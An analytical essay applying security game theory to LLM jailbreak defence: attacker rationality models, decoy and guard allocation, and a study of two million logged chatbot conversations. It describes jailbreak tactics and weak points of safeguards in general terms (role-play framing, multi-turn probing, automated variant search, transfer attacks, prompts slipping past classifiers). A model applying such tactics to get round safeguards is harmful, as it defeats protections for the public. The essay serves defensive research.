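# Automated jailbreak search and safeguards built around human attackers

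## Attackers who choose perfectly and attackers who make mistakes

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to give help its developer has trained or filtered it to refuse, such as working malware or instructions for making a nerve agent. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) describes attackers who wrap a harmful request in a hypothetical scenario or a role-play. Han and Zhu stress that attackers rarely rely on a single message and more often probe over several turns, adjusting to the model's responses. A jailbreak that works across many different harmful requests, rather than just one, is called universal and is worth far more to whoever finds it.

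Developers resist jailbreaks in layers. The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This builds the tendency to refuse into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer may also surround the model with classifiers, separate programs that score text for signs of misuse. An input classifier scores the user's message before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer, sometimes while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off. The outermost layer is account enforcement, in which the developer looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's traffic and warns, slows down or bans the account. An attacker can respond to a refusal by sending another message, but after a ban they have to get a new account.

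Developers can't strengthen these layers without limit, because a stricter classifier also blocks legitimate users such as chemistry students, extra screening uses computing power, and the staff who review flagged accounts have limited time. They have to choose where to focus, and the natural choice is the attacks they actually see. If most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot copy a well-known prompt from a forum and quit after a few refusals, a defence aimed at well-known prompts will stop most of them. But that defence depends on attackers' habits, and a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically may not share them. Game theorists studied a version of this problem in airport security and poaching long before chatbots existed.

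### The defender moves first

Their standard model is the Stackelberg security game. A defender has several targets and too few guards to cover them all. The defender moves first and commits publicly to a set of probabilities, say a guard at one terminal 60% of the time and at another 40%. The attacker sees these probabilities and then picks a target. The attacker can learn how often a guard visits but cannot be sure whether one is there today, as Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) point out in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*. Security agencies have used such games to schedule canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour and anti-poaching patrols in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park.

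De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, give the payoffs in their usual form. Let x_t be the probability that a guard covers target t, R_t the attacker's reward for hitting the target when nobody is guarding it, and P_t the penalty for running into a guard. The attacker's expected payoff from target t is then

U_t = x_t P_t + (1 − x_t) R_t

and the defender has a matching formula with rewards and penalties of its own. A best response is the action that gives an attacker the highest expected payoff against the defence actually in place, which here means the target with the largest U_t. Classical theory assumes that the attacker always finds it. The defender anticipates this and picks the coverage under which the attacker's best response does the least harm.

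De Nittis and Trovò note that when a game is zero-sum, meaning the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, its solution coincides with the minimax solution. This is the allocation of defensive effort that makes the worst possible loss as small as it can be. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, show that for two sites the best split equalises the expected losses at both, provided the budget allows it. If the expected loss were higher at one site, the attacker would go there, and the defender could reduce the loss by moving some protection over from the other.

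Han and Zhu apply the model to jailbreaks. The developer leads by committing to a way of responding, and the attacker follows after seeing each response. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender a payoff of -1, while a safe or blocked conversation gives both sides 0. In their small worked example, the language model answers a role-play request by politely redirecting the user toward something safer. This avoids harm on that turn, but unlike a flat refusal, it keeps that branch of the conversation open and gives the attacker material for a follow-up.

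Solving this game exactly would require working backwards from every possible end of every possible conversation, which is infeasible because the set of possible prompts is unbounded. Han and Zhu instead use a local check, sampling prompts near the one the attacker has just sent and checking how many would have worked. They call it "fragile safety" when the model blocks the attacker's prompt but would let many nearby prompts through. Someone who leaves after trying one prompt won't discover this fragility, but a program that tries a thousand variants probably will.

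Like a guard, a language model developer moves first. The developer has to put a defence in front of the public, and attackers can then study it at leisure. The comparison is loose in places. A developer can patch a filter after release, so its commitment is never quite final, and an outside attacker sees responses but not the probabilities behind them.

### Better responses instead of best ones

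Human attackers often fail to choose the best response. Żychowski and Mańdziuk list limited senses, cognitive biases, partial knowledge and vaguely defined goals among the reasons. De Nittis and Trovò add that poachers attack often, do little surveillance beforehand and spend little time on each attempt, so modelling their mistakes matters more than modelling those of someone planning a single attack on an airport. At first glance, casual jailbreakers are more like the poachers.

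The usual way to model such attackers is quantal response, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. In the logit version, the one that security games mostly use, the attacker chooses option i with probability

exp(λU_i) / Σ_k exp(λU_k)

Here U_i is the expected payoff of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and λ (lambda) is the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the attacker chooses at random. As λ goes to infinity, the term for the best option dominates the sum, so the probability of choosing that option goes to 1 and quantal response becomes best response. If several options tie for best, the attacker chooses among them with equal probability.

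Between these extremes, how often the attacker errs depends on the gap between payoffs. With two options whose payoffs differ by x, the attacker takes the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λx)). Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, plot this curve for λ = 0.2 and λ = 2. Under this formula, when the gap is 5 points, the low-λ attacker picks the better option about 73% of the time and the high-λ attacker more than 99.9% of the time. When the gap is half a point, the figures fall to 52% and 73%, so even the high-λ attacker errs more than a quarter of the time. Goeree and colleagues stress that people make an error less often when it would lose them more, so they give "better responses" rather than the best responses assumed in classical theory.

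λ does not measure intelligence. It multiplies payoffs, so its size depends on their units. If payoffs are written in cents instead of dollars, the same behaviour gives a λ one hundredth as large. Goeree and colleagues also point out that the noise may reflect influences the analyst cannot observe, and economists mostly read it that way. A jailbreaker who keeps returning to an unproductive trick because they enjoy it will appear in the data to have a low λ.

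McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the idea to game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, where all the players choose noisily and expect the others to do the same. Security games mostly use a one-sided version, in which the defender optimises exactly against an attacker who makes mistakes. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, call its solution a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. They prove that, under a mild condition on the payoffs, its value to the defender approaches the classical value as λ grows, so the model of a perfect attacker is a limiting case of this one.

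Quantal response still credits the attacker with correct expected payoffs, and all the error lies in the choosing. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, dropped that assumption. Their subjective utility quantal response keeps the logit formula and replaces expected value with a weighted sum of features that the attacker can see:

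w₁ × (probability of a guard) + w₂ × (reward) + w₃ × (penalty)

This score adds up weighted terms for the guard, reward and penalty, as someone might when judging a target at a glance, whereas an expected value multiplies probabilities by payoffs. With λ set to 1, the weights fitted to the choices of 33 people in ten games were −9.85 for the guard, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Under those weights, ten extra percentage points of guard coverage deter people as much as a cut of about 2.7 points in the reward, however large the reward is. Someone maximizing expected value would be deterred more by the same extra coverage when more was at stake.

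Other models of error include anchoring theory, in which people see probabilities as closer to equal than they are, and prospect theory, in which they treat gains and losses differently. Żychowski and Mańdziuk report no consensus on which model comes closest to human behaviour. In jailbreaking, the equivalent of a visible feature might be how famous a prompt is or how final a refusal sounds, and these need not have much to do with the chance of success.

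### Two routes and one guard

A small zero-sum example shows how much a defender can gain by counting on an attacker's mistakes, and how much it can lose. The attacker chooses between route A, which is worth 10 if unguarded, and route B, which is worth 6 if unguarded. A guarded route is worth nothing. The defender has one guard, who stands at A with probability c and at B with probability 1 − c. On average, route A is therefore worth 10(1 − c) to the attacker, and route B is worth 6c.

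The minimax split makes the two routes equally valuable to the attacker. Setting 10(1 − c) = 6c gives c = 0.625, so either route is worth 3.75. The defender can rely on that figure without knowing anything about the attacker, because an attacker who chooses brilliantly gets the same 3.75 as one who tosses a coin or always takes route A out of habit.

Suppose the defender has watched past attackers and concluded that they behave like quantal responders with λ = 0.1, who react only weakly to differences in payoff. It then makes sense to guard the richer route, A, more heavily, because these attackers will shift only partly to B. The defender's average loss is lowest at a c of about 0.78, where route A is worth 2.20 to an attacker and route B is worth 4.68. The attackers choose B only 56% of the time, so the loss is about 3.59. A best responder would choose B every time, and the loss would be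 4.68. Compared with the minimax split, tuning the defense to past attackers lowers the loss by about 0.16 if they behave as expected and raises it by about 0.93 against a best responder.

| Probability that the guard is at A | Loss to a random attacker (λ = 0) | Loss to an attacker with λ = 0.1 | Loss to a best responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 (minimax split) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.78 (tuned to λ = 0.1) | 3.44 | 3.59 | 4.68 |
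| 1.00 (tuned to λ = 0) | 3.00 | 3.87 | 6.00 |

The bottom row shows the extreme case, a defender who is convinced that attackers choose blindly and so always keeps the guard at A. This defender does very well against attackers who do choose blindly, but does worse than the minimax split against attackers who pay even slight attention (λ = 0.1).

The lopsided trade in the middle row also appears at other values of λ. Let d be the attacker's extra payoff from taking route B instead of route A, and q the probability that the attacker takes B. The defender's average loss is 3.75 + d(q − 0.625). A best responder always takes B when d is positive, which raises the loss by 0.375d. An attacker with a low λ has a q only slightly above one half, which lowers the loss, but by less than 0.125d, and q rises as d grows. At the tuned split, this gain and the risk from a best responder are both proportional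 to 1/λ, so the risk stays at about six times the gain for every λ above roughly 0.04. Below that value, the guard always stays at A. The ratio differs in other games, and tuning has helped defenders against human players in experiments with more targets. Still, a defender facing this particular trade would need to be quite sure that its attackers make mistakes.

The defender would also need to be sure of the kind of mistake attackers make. The weights that Nguyen and colleagues fitted can illustrate this for the two routes, though nobody fitted them to this game. An attacker with those weights dislikes guards so much that at the 0.78 split they choose B about 98% of the time and collect about 4.64, nearly as much as a best responder. They calculate no expected values, but by following a crude rule of thumb they happen to exploit the gap that the defender opened when it tuned for a different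 kind of mistake.

### What a best response takes

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon listed what classical theory assumes about people who choose: they rank outcomes consistently, know what each action leads to, and can compute which action is best. He found no evidence that people perform these computations when facing a choice of any complexity. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning have made similar assumptions about attackers. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) model an adversary who acts rationally toward a goal, with some knowledge of the classifier and some ability to manipulate data, and they derive the optimal attack from those assumptions.

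Together, the two lists give four requirements for a true best response: the right objective, knowledge of the defence, access to every possible action, and enough search to find the best one. Each of the following cases is judged against these requirements.

Choosing the right objective can be hard for an attacker. Biggio and colleagues write the adversary's goal as a function to maximise, such as the share of malicious messages that a spam filter lets through, which a spammer can measure directly. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions from a language model has to know whether the instructions are any good, and an amateur may be unable to tell. An automated attacker relies on a judge, a program (often itself a language model) that scores whether an attempt worked. If the judge gives high scores to answers that sound compliant but contain nothing useful, more search will produce more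 such answers.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the defence. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) divide this knowledge into the training data, the features the system uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with white-box access has all four. Biggio and Roli recommend this setting for worst-case tests because it gives an upper estimate of the damage an attack can do. An attacker with partial knowledge can train a substitute model, develop attacks on it, and hope they transfer, meaning that they also work on a target they weren't developed on. An attacker with black-box access sees only what the system returns to a query. Biggio and Roli observe that even this attacker knows something about the system. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, knows that it detects malware and can guess what kind of data went into it. For language models,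 white-box access means access to the weights and gradients. The gradients show how small changes to the input would shift the output. The public has this access only for models whose developers release the weights.

An attacker's choices are limited both by what is feasible and by what the attacker thinks of. Biggio and colleagues call the first limit capability. A malware author can rewrite a program only in ways that leave it working, and a jailbreaker can disguise a question only so far before the answer stops being useful. Simon described the second limit when he separated the alternatives open to a chooser from the smaller set that the chooser "considers". A person who knows ten jailbreak tricks can choose only among those ten, however shrewdly. The logit formula gives every option on the list some chance of being chosen, so no value of λ describes an attacker who never thinks of one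 of them.

Biggio and Roli allow for an attacker who knows the target's learning algorithm but still cannot optimise against it, because the calculation is intractable. In chess, for example, Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal sequences, and that by looking only for clearly won positions he could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than a hundred. This method finds a satisfactory move, but not necessarily the best one. That may not be a handicap for a jailbreaker. Under the payoffs that Han and Zhu use, all jailbreaks are worth the same, so an attacker loses only by stopping before the first success.

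Automation helps with some of these four things more than others. Computing power directly expands the search by letting a program try far more variants than a person would bother to type. Computing power alone doesn't reveal a closed model's weights, and automation may make the objective worse by replacing a person's judgment with an automated judge. An automated attacker that lacks one of the four also makes errors, though they may differ from the human errors a defender has learned to expect.

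### Defences that need their attackers to err

A behavioural defence depends for its strength on the attacker's regular errors or habits. In the two-route game, the 0.78 split is a behavioural defence, unlike the 0.625 split. The test is whether losses rise when the same defence faces an attacker without those errors or habits. They probably would for a filter built mainly from prompts popular on forums, and for a ban policy that works because abusers keep using the same account.

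Many other defences have only been tested against people. Suppose a developer pays testers to attack a new classifier and they all fail. The classifier may cover every route well, or the testers may never have tried the open one. Their failure alone doesn't show which, and it can even mislead the developer. If testers in the two-route game always go for the bigger prize, a guard who never leaves A loses nothing, while the minimax split loses 3.75. On that evidence a developer would choose to always guard A, which loses 6 to a best responder. The remedy for a defence tested only against people is to test it against other attackers, and it may well hold. A behavioural defence needs a redesign if it faces attackers without the habit it relies on.

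A randomised defence does not have to rely on the attacker making mistakes. The minimax guard keeps even a perfect attacker guessing, and the figure of 3.75 already allows for that. Decoys, which are fake systems, files, credentials or answers placed to mislead or expose an attacker, can work through this kind of uncertainty or through the attacker's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues see a mismatch in the research on decoys, which are meant to induce mistakes, yet most models of them assume an attacker who makes none. In their own model, the attacker knows how likely a decoy is at each point of a network but cannot easily tell a decoy from the real thing. To that extent the decoy works as the guard does, and even a best responder cannot avoid the uncertainty. A decoy is a behavioural defence if a careful intruder could recognise it but people in a hurry usually don't.

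Giving up early isn't always an error either. If each attempt takes a person ten minutes, quitting after five refusals may be the right choice given what success is worth to them. A program that makes an attempt for a fraction of a cent faces different payoffs, so it will continue past the point where the person stopped, even if both have the same λ. A defence that relied on people quitting is therefore weaker against the program, even though those people weren't making a mistake. Rate limits and account bans are meant to make attempts slower or more expensive again.

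## Security games played against people and against misjudged attackers

In the two-route game, a defender who tuned the guard to attackers' mistakes risked losing about six times what they could gain. Researchers have since tried this kind of tuning against real people, in games with more targets and non-zero-sum payoffs, and it usually improved the defender's results.

### Eight gates and three guards

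In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) used an online game modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Players acted as the attacker and picked one of eight gates to open, knowing that guards stood at three of them. For each gate, the screen showed the probability of a guard, the reward if there was none and the penalty if there was one. The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them 50 cents plus a cent for every point they won. Players didn't learn which attacks had succeeded until the end. The team tested ten ways of placing the guards on each of seven sets of payoffs, with 80 to 91 people facing each combination.

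Three of the ten plans were designed for a quantal responder. Two used the ordinary logit formula, with λ at 0.55 or 0.76, and the third added a preference for the least guarded gate. On six of the seven sets of payoffs, all three earned the defender significantly more than the plan designed for a perfect attacker, who always makes the best response. They beat the minimax split on all seven. About 67% of the time, players chose a different gate from the one predicted for a best responder.

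One set of payoffs shows what went wrong for the perfect-attacker plan. The plan spread the guards so that attacking any gate earned the attacker about 1 point on average, but the defender's results varied widely between gates. The defender gained an average of 5.8 points from an attack on gate 2, which was guarded 78% of the time, and lost 6 points from an attack on gate 6, which was never guarded. The plan assumed the attacker would choose gate 2, but only 11% of players did. The most popular choice, at 27%, was gate 8, which had no guard and gave the attacker a certain 1 point.

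Yang and colleagues list the guard probabilities and the players' choices for each gate, and multiplying them out gives the defender's results in points:

| Plan | Average against the players | Against a best responder | If everyone attacks the defender's worst gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-attacker plan | −0.15 | 5.8, if ties go the defender's way | −6.0 |
| Quantal plan (λ = 0.76) | 1.27 | 3.2 | −3.9 |
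| Minimax split | −0.19 | −0.2 | −0.25 |

Against these players, the perfect-attacker plan did hardly any better than the minimax split and was much riskier. The quantal plan would have earned less against a cooperative best responder, but it did better against the actual players. It also has a bad gate, which 2% of players chose. Across the seven sets, the minimax split generally had the best worst case and the perfect-attacker plan one of the poorest, with the quantal plans in between.

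Crowd workers playing for cents may be unusually careless, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. A plan tuned to the crowd workers' mistakes still earned more than the plan that assumes a perfect attacker on all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant on 19 of them. The experts chose only slightly better than the crowd workers. Fitting the ordinary quantal model gave a λ of 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the crowd workers. Under the logit formula, if one gate is worth a point more than another, the experts would choose it 71% of the time and the crowd workers 68%.

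### Limiting the damage instead of predicting the mistake

A quantal plan is only as good as its prediction of where people will go wrong. If the model gives a gate almost no chance of attack, the plan may leave it almost unguarded, and the defender suffers when people choose it anyway. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, therefore proposed a method called MATCH, which makes no prediction about mistakes and limits what they can cost. The defender still plans for a best response but accepts only plans that satisfy a condition for every target j that isn't already certain to have a guard:

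(defender's payoff at the best response − defender's payoff at j) ≤ β × (attacker's payoff at the best response − attacker's payoff at j)

With β = 1, a mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff by 2 points can lower the defender's by at most 2. Setting β to 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as the minimax split, and a very large β gives the perfect-attacker plan. When a target ties with the best response, the right-hand side is zero, so the defender can't do worse there than at the target it expected the attacker to choose. That rules out the plan in the table above, where gates 2 and 6 were worth the same to the attacker but differed by nearly 12 points for the defender.

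Pita and colleagues set β to 1 without tuning it and compared MATCH with a quantal plan on 100 new sets of payoffs. MATCH did significantly better on 42 and worse on 6, with no significant difference on the other 52. On 83 of the 100 sets, a statistical test rejected the quantal model's predictions of how often players would choose each gate.

The quantal plan might have lost to MATCH because λ was badly chosen. The researchers took 15 of the sets that MATCH had won and fitted λ to each one separately, which gave values from 0.01 to 1.39. A better λ wasn't enough: MATCH still won 8 of the sets and drew the other 7, and the test rejected the refitted model's predictions in all 15 cases. Because the sets were all ones the quantal plan had already lost, the result doesn't show how a refitted plan would do in general.

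Nguyen and colleagues instead changed the model, replacing expected value with the weighted score described earlier. The share of payoff sets on which the predictions passed the test rose from 8% to 51%. A plan built on this model beat MATCH on 13 of 22 sets and lost on one. The advantage was smaller when the team gave MATCH the same score and tuned its β (5 wins to 3), and against the intelligence experts (6 to 3). In a larger game with 24 gates and nine guards, the plan won 8 to 3 with the weights from the small game, and 11 to 1 after the researchers refitted them to 388 choices from the larger game.

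Modelling attackers' mistakes works better than only limiting the damage when the model fits the attackers at hand. That fit can fail when only the size of the game changes, or when people play repeatedly. De Nittis and Trovò describe poaching games played over several rounds, in which the same kind of weighted score wrongly implied that people were attracted to heavily guarded areas, although they mostly attacked lightly guarded ones. A better model had to account for people overweighting high probabilities and remembering earlier rounds. People tended to return to targets like those where they had succeeded and to avoid targets like those where they had failed.

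### Decoys on a network full of ties

In August 2026, Rahman and colleagues extended the question to computer networks. In their game, the defender sets the probability of a decoy at each point of a network, and the attacker then picks one target. The smaller network has eight points, made up of five software systems and three physical devices, all with real published vulnerabilities. The larger network adds backup copies of the same systems, for sixteen points. The team scored the vulnerabilities under two versions of a standard severity scale, which made four games. Before each side's expenses, the defender gains five times the target's value to the attacker if it catches the attacker, and loses ten times the target's value to the defender if it doesn't. The two sides value the targets differently, so the games aren't zero-sum.

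The researchers tested what happens when the defender misjudges the attacker. In each game, they computed quantal plans for six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and ran each plan against simulated attackers whose true λ took the same six values. The quantal plan beat the perfect-attacker plan in all 144 combinations, though often by a tiny margin. On the larger network under the newer severity scores, it saved between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a loss of about 77, which is less than 1%. Under the older scores, the perfect-attacker plan had a predicted loss of 63.1, but its loss in the simulations was about 80.

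Rahman and colleagues had expected the quantal plan to win by spreading decoys more widely, but under the newer scores the two plans put decoys at the same points with almost the same probabilities. The difference came from ties, where the attacker has several best responses. As Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2021) note in *Anchoring Theory in Sequential Stackelberg Games*, the solution of a Stackelberg game isn't well defined in that case, so theorists usually add a rule that the attacker picks the response the defender prefers. The resulting solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, is the standard perfect-attacker plan.

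Such ties are common because the plan itself creates them. The defender wants the attacker to choose a particular target, so it protects the others until they are no better for the attacker than that one. Protecting them further would be wasteful, so the plan tends to leave several targets exactly tied. On the larger network under the newer scores, five targets tied: three copies of a server with the Log4Shell flaw and two gateways with a flaw called Ripple20. The perfect-attacker plan predicted a loss of 76.92, which is what the defender suffers if the attacker picks the defender's preferred target among the five. A quantal attacker chooses each of the five equally often, whatever its λ, and the actual loss was up to 77.45.

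For an attacker with a very high λ, the plan overstates the defender's payoff by

(defender's payoff at the best of the tied targets) − (average payoff over all the tied targets)

The overstatement was about half a point under the newer scores. It was about 17 points under the older ones, where nine targets tied, with losses ranging from 63.1 to 91.7.

Game theorists usually reply that the defender can shift its coverage very slightly to make the preferred target strictly best for the attacker. This works on an attacker who notices every difference. But if λ is 2 and the preferred target is better by 0.01 points, the attacker picks it only about 2% more often than the next one. To steer a quantal attacker, the defender has to open a gap of roughly 1/λ, and a shift that large leaves the defender worse off elsewhere in the game. The quantal plan is instead designed from the start for an attacker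 who splits its choices among tied targets. At high λ, it makes the tied targets about equally bad for the defender.

The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate test on the larger network. The team varied five features of the game, such as the reward for a capture and the cost of decoys, and tried five values of each. In all 25 settings the quantal plan won against attackers at four levels of λ, and its advantage grew with the reward for a capture. The percentages are hard to reconcile with the other results, because the 25 settings include the default rewards, under which the main experiments found a gain of less than 1% with the newer scores and roughly 18% with the older ones. Rahman and colleagues rescaled the payoffs separately for each setting, which may account for some of the difference, but they don't reconcile the figures. The evidence that the quantal plan has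 an advantage is stronger than the evidence for how large it is.

They also tested one quantal plan, tuned to λ = 2, against 18 simulated attackers, many of whom didn't follow the logit formula. It beat the perfect-attacker plan against 12 of them and roughly tied against two. Its largest win, by 1.08 points, came against an attacker who chose, from all targets within half a point of the best, the one that hurt the defender most. It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against four attackers who usually or always attacked the target that the perfect-attacker plan expected. Hedging against mistakes slightly lowers the defender's payoff when the attacker makes none and breaks ties in the defender's favor.

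All of these attackers were simulated, and both networks use the same eight vulnerabilities. Each game lasts one move, so the players can't learn from earlier moves. The values of λ also need careful interpretation, because Rahman and colleagues based their realistic range on experiments like the gate game, where payoffs run from −10 to 10. In the decoy game, a successful attack can be worth about 100 points. An attacker with a λ of 2 therefore chooses much more accurately in the decoy game than a person with the same λ does in the gate game, and makes few mistakes except between targets that are nearly equal in value.

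### The most damaging attacker

On the smaller network under the newer scores, the defender lost the most to a moderately rational attacker, even with a plan made for the right λ. The loss was 47.34 against a nearly random attacker (λ = 0.1), 51.19 at λ = 0.5, and 49.88 at λ = 2. As λ grew further, the loss approached 48.94, the value for a perfectly rational attacker.

A nearly random attacker is a weak opponent because it wastes many attacks on targets of little value. A perfect attacker chooses well but predictably, so in a game that isn't zero-sum, the defender can steer it toward a target that hurts the defender less. The attacker with λ = 0.5 probably does the most damage because it tends to avoid poor targets but is too erratic to steer. Under the logit formula, it picks the better of two targets 92% of the time when they are 5 points apart, but only 56% of the time when they are half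 a point apart.

This couldn't happen in a zero-sum game, where the defender gains whatever the attacker loses by making a mistake. Targets that are worth the same to the attacker are also worth the same to the defender, so it doesn't matter how the attacker breaks ties. The plan built for a perfect attacker is then the minimax split, which is safe against every attacker. Yang and colleagues left a zero-sum set of payoffs out of their experiment partly because several of the plans they wanted to compare would have been identical.

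In other games, the two plans differ. The minimax split is still safe but may give up a lot, as it did at the gates. The perfect-attacker plan is no longer cautious, because it relies on the attacker choosing perfectly and breaking ties in the defender's favour.

The kind of game jailbreaking resembles depends on what the attackers want. With the payoffs that Han and Zhu use, it is zero-sum, so a developer who prepares for a perfect attacker will do no worse against a clumsy one. Actual attackers have more varied goals. One may work hard to get a rude poem that barely harms the developer, and another may come across help with a weapon while looking for something milder. A developer who expects attackers to pursue only what they value most could leave a serious gap that someone finds by accident.

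### What mistakes reveal

The defenders so far have known what each target is worth to the attacker. A real defender has to work this out from what attackers do, and Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, show that an attacker who makes mistakes can be easier to read than one who doesn't. Under the logit formula, if an attacker chooses option i with probability q_i and option j with probability q_j, then

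ln(q_i / q_j) = λ(U_i − U_j)

The frequencies therefore show which option the attacker prefers and by how much. If λ is 1 and the attacker picks one target three times as often as another, the difference in payoff is ln 3, or about 1.1 points. A best responder would always pick the better target, regardless of how much better it was.

To measure a best responder's preferences, the defender has to keep changing its defence and look for the points where the attacker switches targets. Wu and colleagues cite earlier results in which the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the size of the game. If the attacker is quantal and the defender can see the full choice frequencies, a defender with m possible actions needs to try only m suitable defences, however many options the attacker has. De Nittis and Trovò report that three defences are enough in security games where each target's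 payoff changes linearly with its coverage.

In practice, a defender sees individual attacks and has to estimate the frequencies from them. It needs more observations as the attacker's rarest choice becomes rarer. An attacker with a high λ rarely makes mistakes, so the advantage shrinks as the attacker improves. In simulations, Wu and colleagues partly made up for this by varying the defence whenever the attacker's choices concentrated on one option, but this also worked less well as λ rose further.

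They give a small example of why the defender should care about options that a perfect attacker would never use. The attacker gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from another, whatever the defender does. If the attacker takes the better action, the defender earns 0.9 from defence X and 1.1 from defence Y. If the attacker takes the worse one, X earns 100 and Y loses 99. Against a perfect attacker, Y is better by 0.2. Suppose instead that λ is 8, which is within the range that Wu and colleagues quote for people when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The attacker then takes the worse action 31% of the time, so Y loses about 30 on average and X earns about 32. A defender who had only watched perfect attackers could not know that the two actions were almost equally good for the attacker.

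The method needs λ from another source, because the frequencies can be used to estimate only the product of λ and the difference in payoffs. An attacker who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can leave the same record as one who cares little but chooses carefully. Wu and colleagues also tested the method only on simulated attackers who had no reason to hide their preferences. Still, a developer who reads misuse logs to learn what attackers want relies partly on evidence from their bad choices, and would get less of it from attackers who rarely choose badly.

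## Human jailbreakers in two million logged conversations

Researchers can also use misuse logs to see how inventive attackers are. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) gathered 2,224,629 conversations between people and chatbots from six public datasets. Almost 90% came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large logs of general chatbot use. Other sources included ShareGPT, a site where people posted their wildest ChatGPT conversations, and two events at the DEF CON hacker conference where visitors tried to make models misbehave.

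Automatic classifiers scored the messages for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side passed 0.5, and as a successful one if the chatbot's side did too. They found 110,229 attempts, about 5% of all conversations, and a third of those attempts succeeded. The team then sampled up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset, which left 103,981 to analyse.

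They computed twelve measures of complexity. Some are simple, such as length and variety of vocabulary. Others measure how far a compression program can shrink the text and how well a small language model can predict it. Others also estimate how much a reader has to hold in mind, based on how densely the text refers to people and things.

To compare jailbreaks with ordinary chat, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta. Pick one text at random from each group, and call their scores on some measure X and Y. Then

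δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

A δ of 1 means every jailbreak scores higher than every ordinary text, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means neither group tends to score higher. Creo and colleagues treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. The mean over 36 comparisons was 0.016, which, if there are no ties, means the jailbreak scores higher in 50.8% of pairs of one jailbreak and one ordinary text.

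The mean makes the groups look more alike than they are, because positive and negative differences cancel out. The 36 comparisons also appear to cover twelve measures for each of three pairs of groups, so a third of them compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones. The individual results are better evidence, and only three passed the threshold, all from comparing successful jailbreaks with ordinary chat. The jailbreaks were longer (0.20), had a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and scored lower on the compression measure (−0.16). All three results may reflect the difference in length, since the vocabulary and compression scores both tend to fall as texts get longer.

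### A ceiling and a fragile balance

Only WildChat had dates over a long enough period to show a trend. The complexity of its users' messages stayed flat from month to month (mean δ of −0.025), and so did their toxicity. Toxic answers from the chatbot fell in June 2023 (δ of −0.217) and stayed lower, apart from a slight rise in the last month.

Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity barely above normal conversation, perhaps because of limits on human thought and language. If so, developers can catch up with everyday users rather than face an endless escalation. But Creo and colleagues call this a fragile equilibrium, because researchers or other experts might build more complex attacks that laypeople could copy before defences adapt. They therefore consider publishing new jailbreaks a serious hazard.

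This is an unusually direct statement of the worry that safeguards hold partly because human attackers are limited. The argument depends on there being a limit to how complex human jailbreaks get, and some of the evidence for one is weak. For example, Creo and colleagues tested whether complexity follows a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are rare but keep turning up, and took its absence as a sign of natural limits. But a lognormal distribution, one of the alternatives they tested, has no upper limit either.

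### Toxic conversations are not always jailbreaks

Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak by its outcome, as any conversation that produces harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, because intent is hard to measure. Their scoring rule doesn't quite follow that definition. It counts a conversation as ordinary if a polite request gets a toxic answer. It also counts a polite request for working malware as ordinary, even if the model helps, as long as neither side uses offensive language. But it counts a user who only swears at the chatbot as attempting a jailbreak.

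In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic were sexual. The tool flagged 6.05% of all user messages, and Detoxify, the classifier that Creo and colleagues used for most of their data, flagged 8.12%. Only 3.73% were flagged by both.

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 opening messages that users sent to a public chatbot, many of them by hand. They judged 7.10% to be toxic and 1.75% to be deliberate attempts to trick the model, so about a quarter of the toxic messages were jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 10.5% of those jailbreaks and Google's Perspective tool caught 1.2%. Toxicity scores also miss the answers that successful jailbreaks produce. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from online communities. Prompts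 from the main families got GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden questions 68.5% of the time, but almost none of the answers to prompts from the oldest and most widespread family scored as toxic.

This mixing pulls the measured difference towards zero. Let p be the share of labelled jailbreaks that are genuine, and q the share of the "ordinary" group that consists of missed jailbreaks. If each mislabelled conversation resembles the group it really belongs to, then

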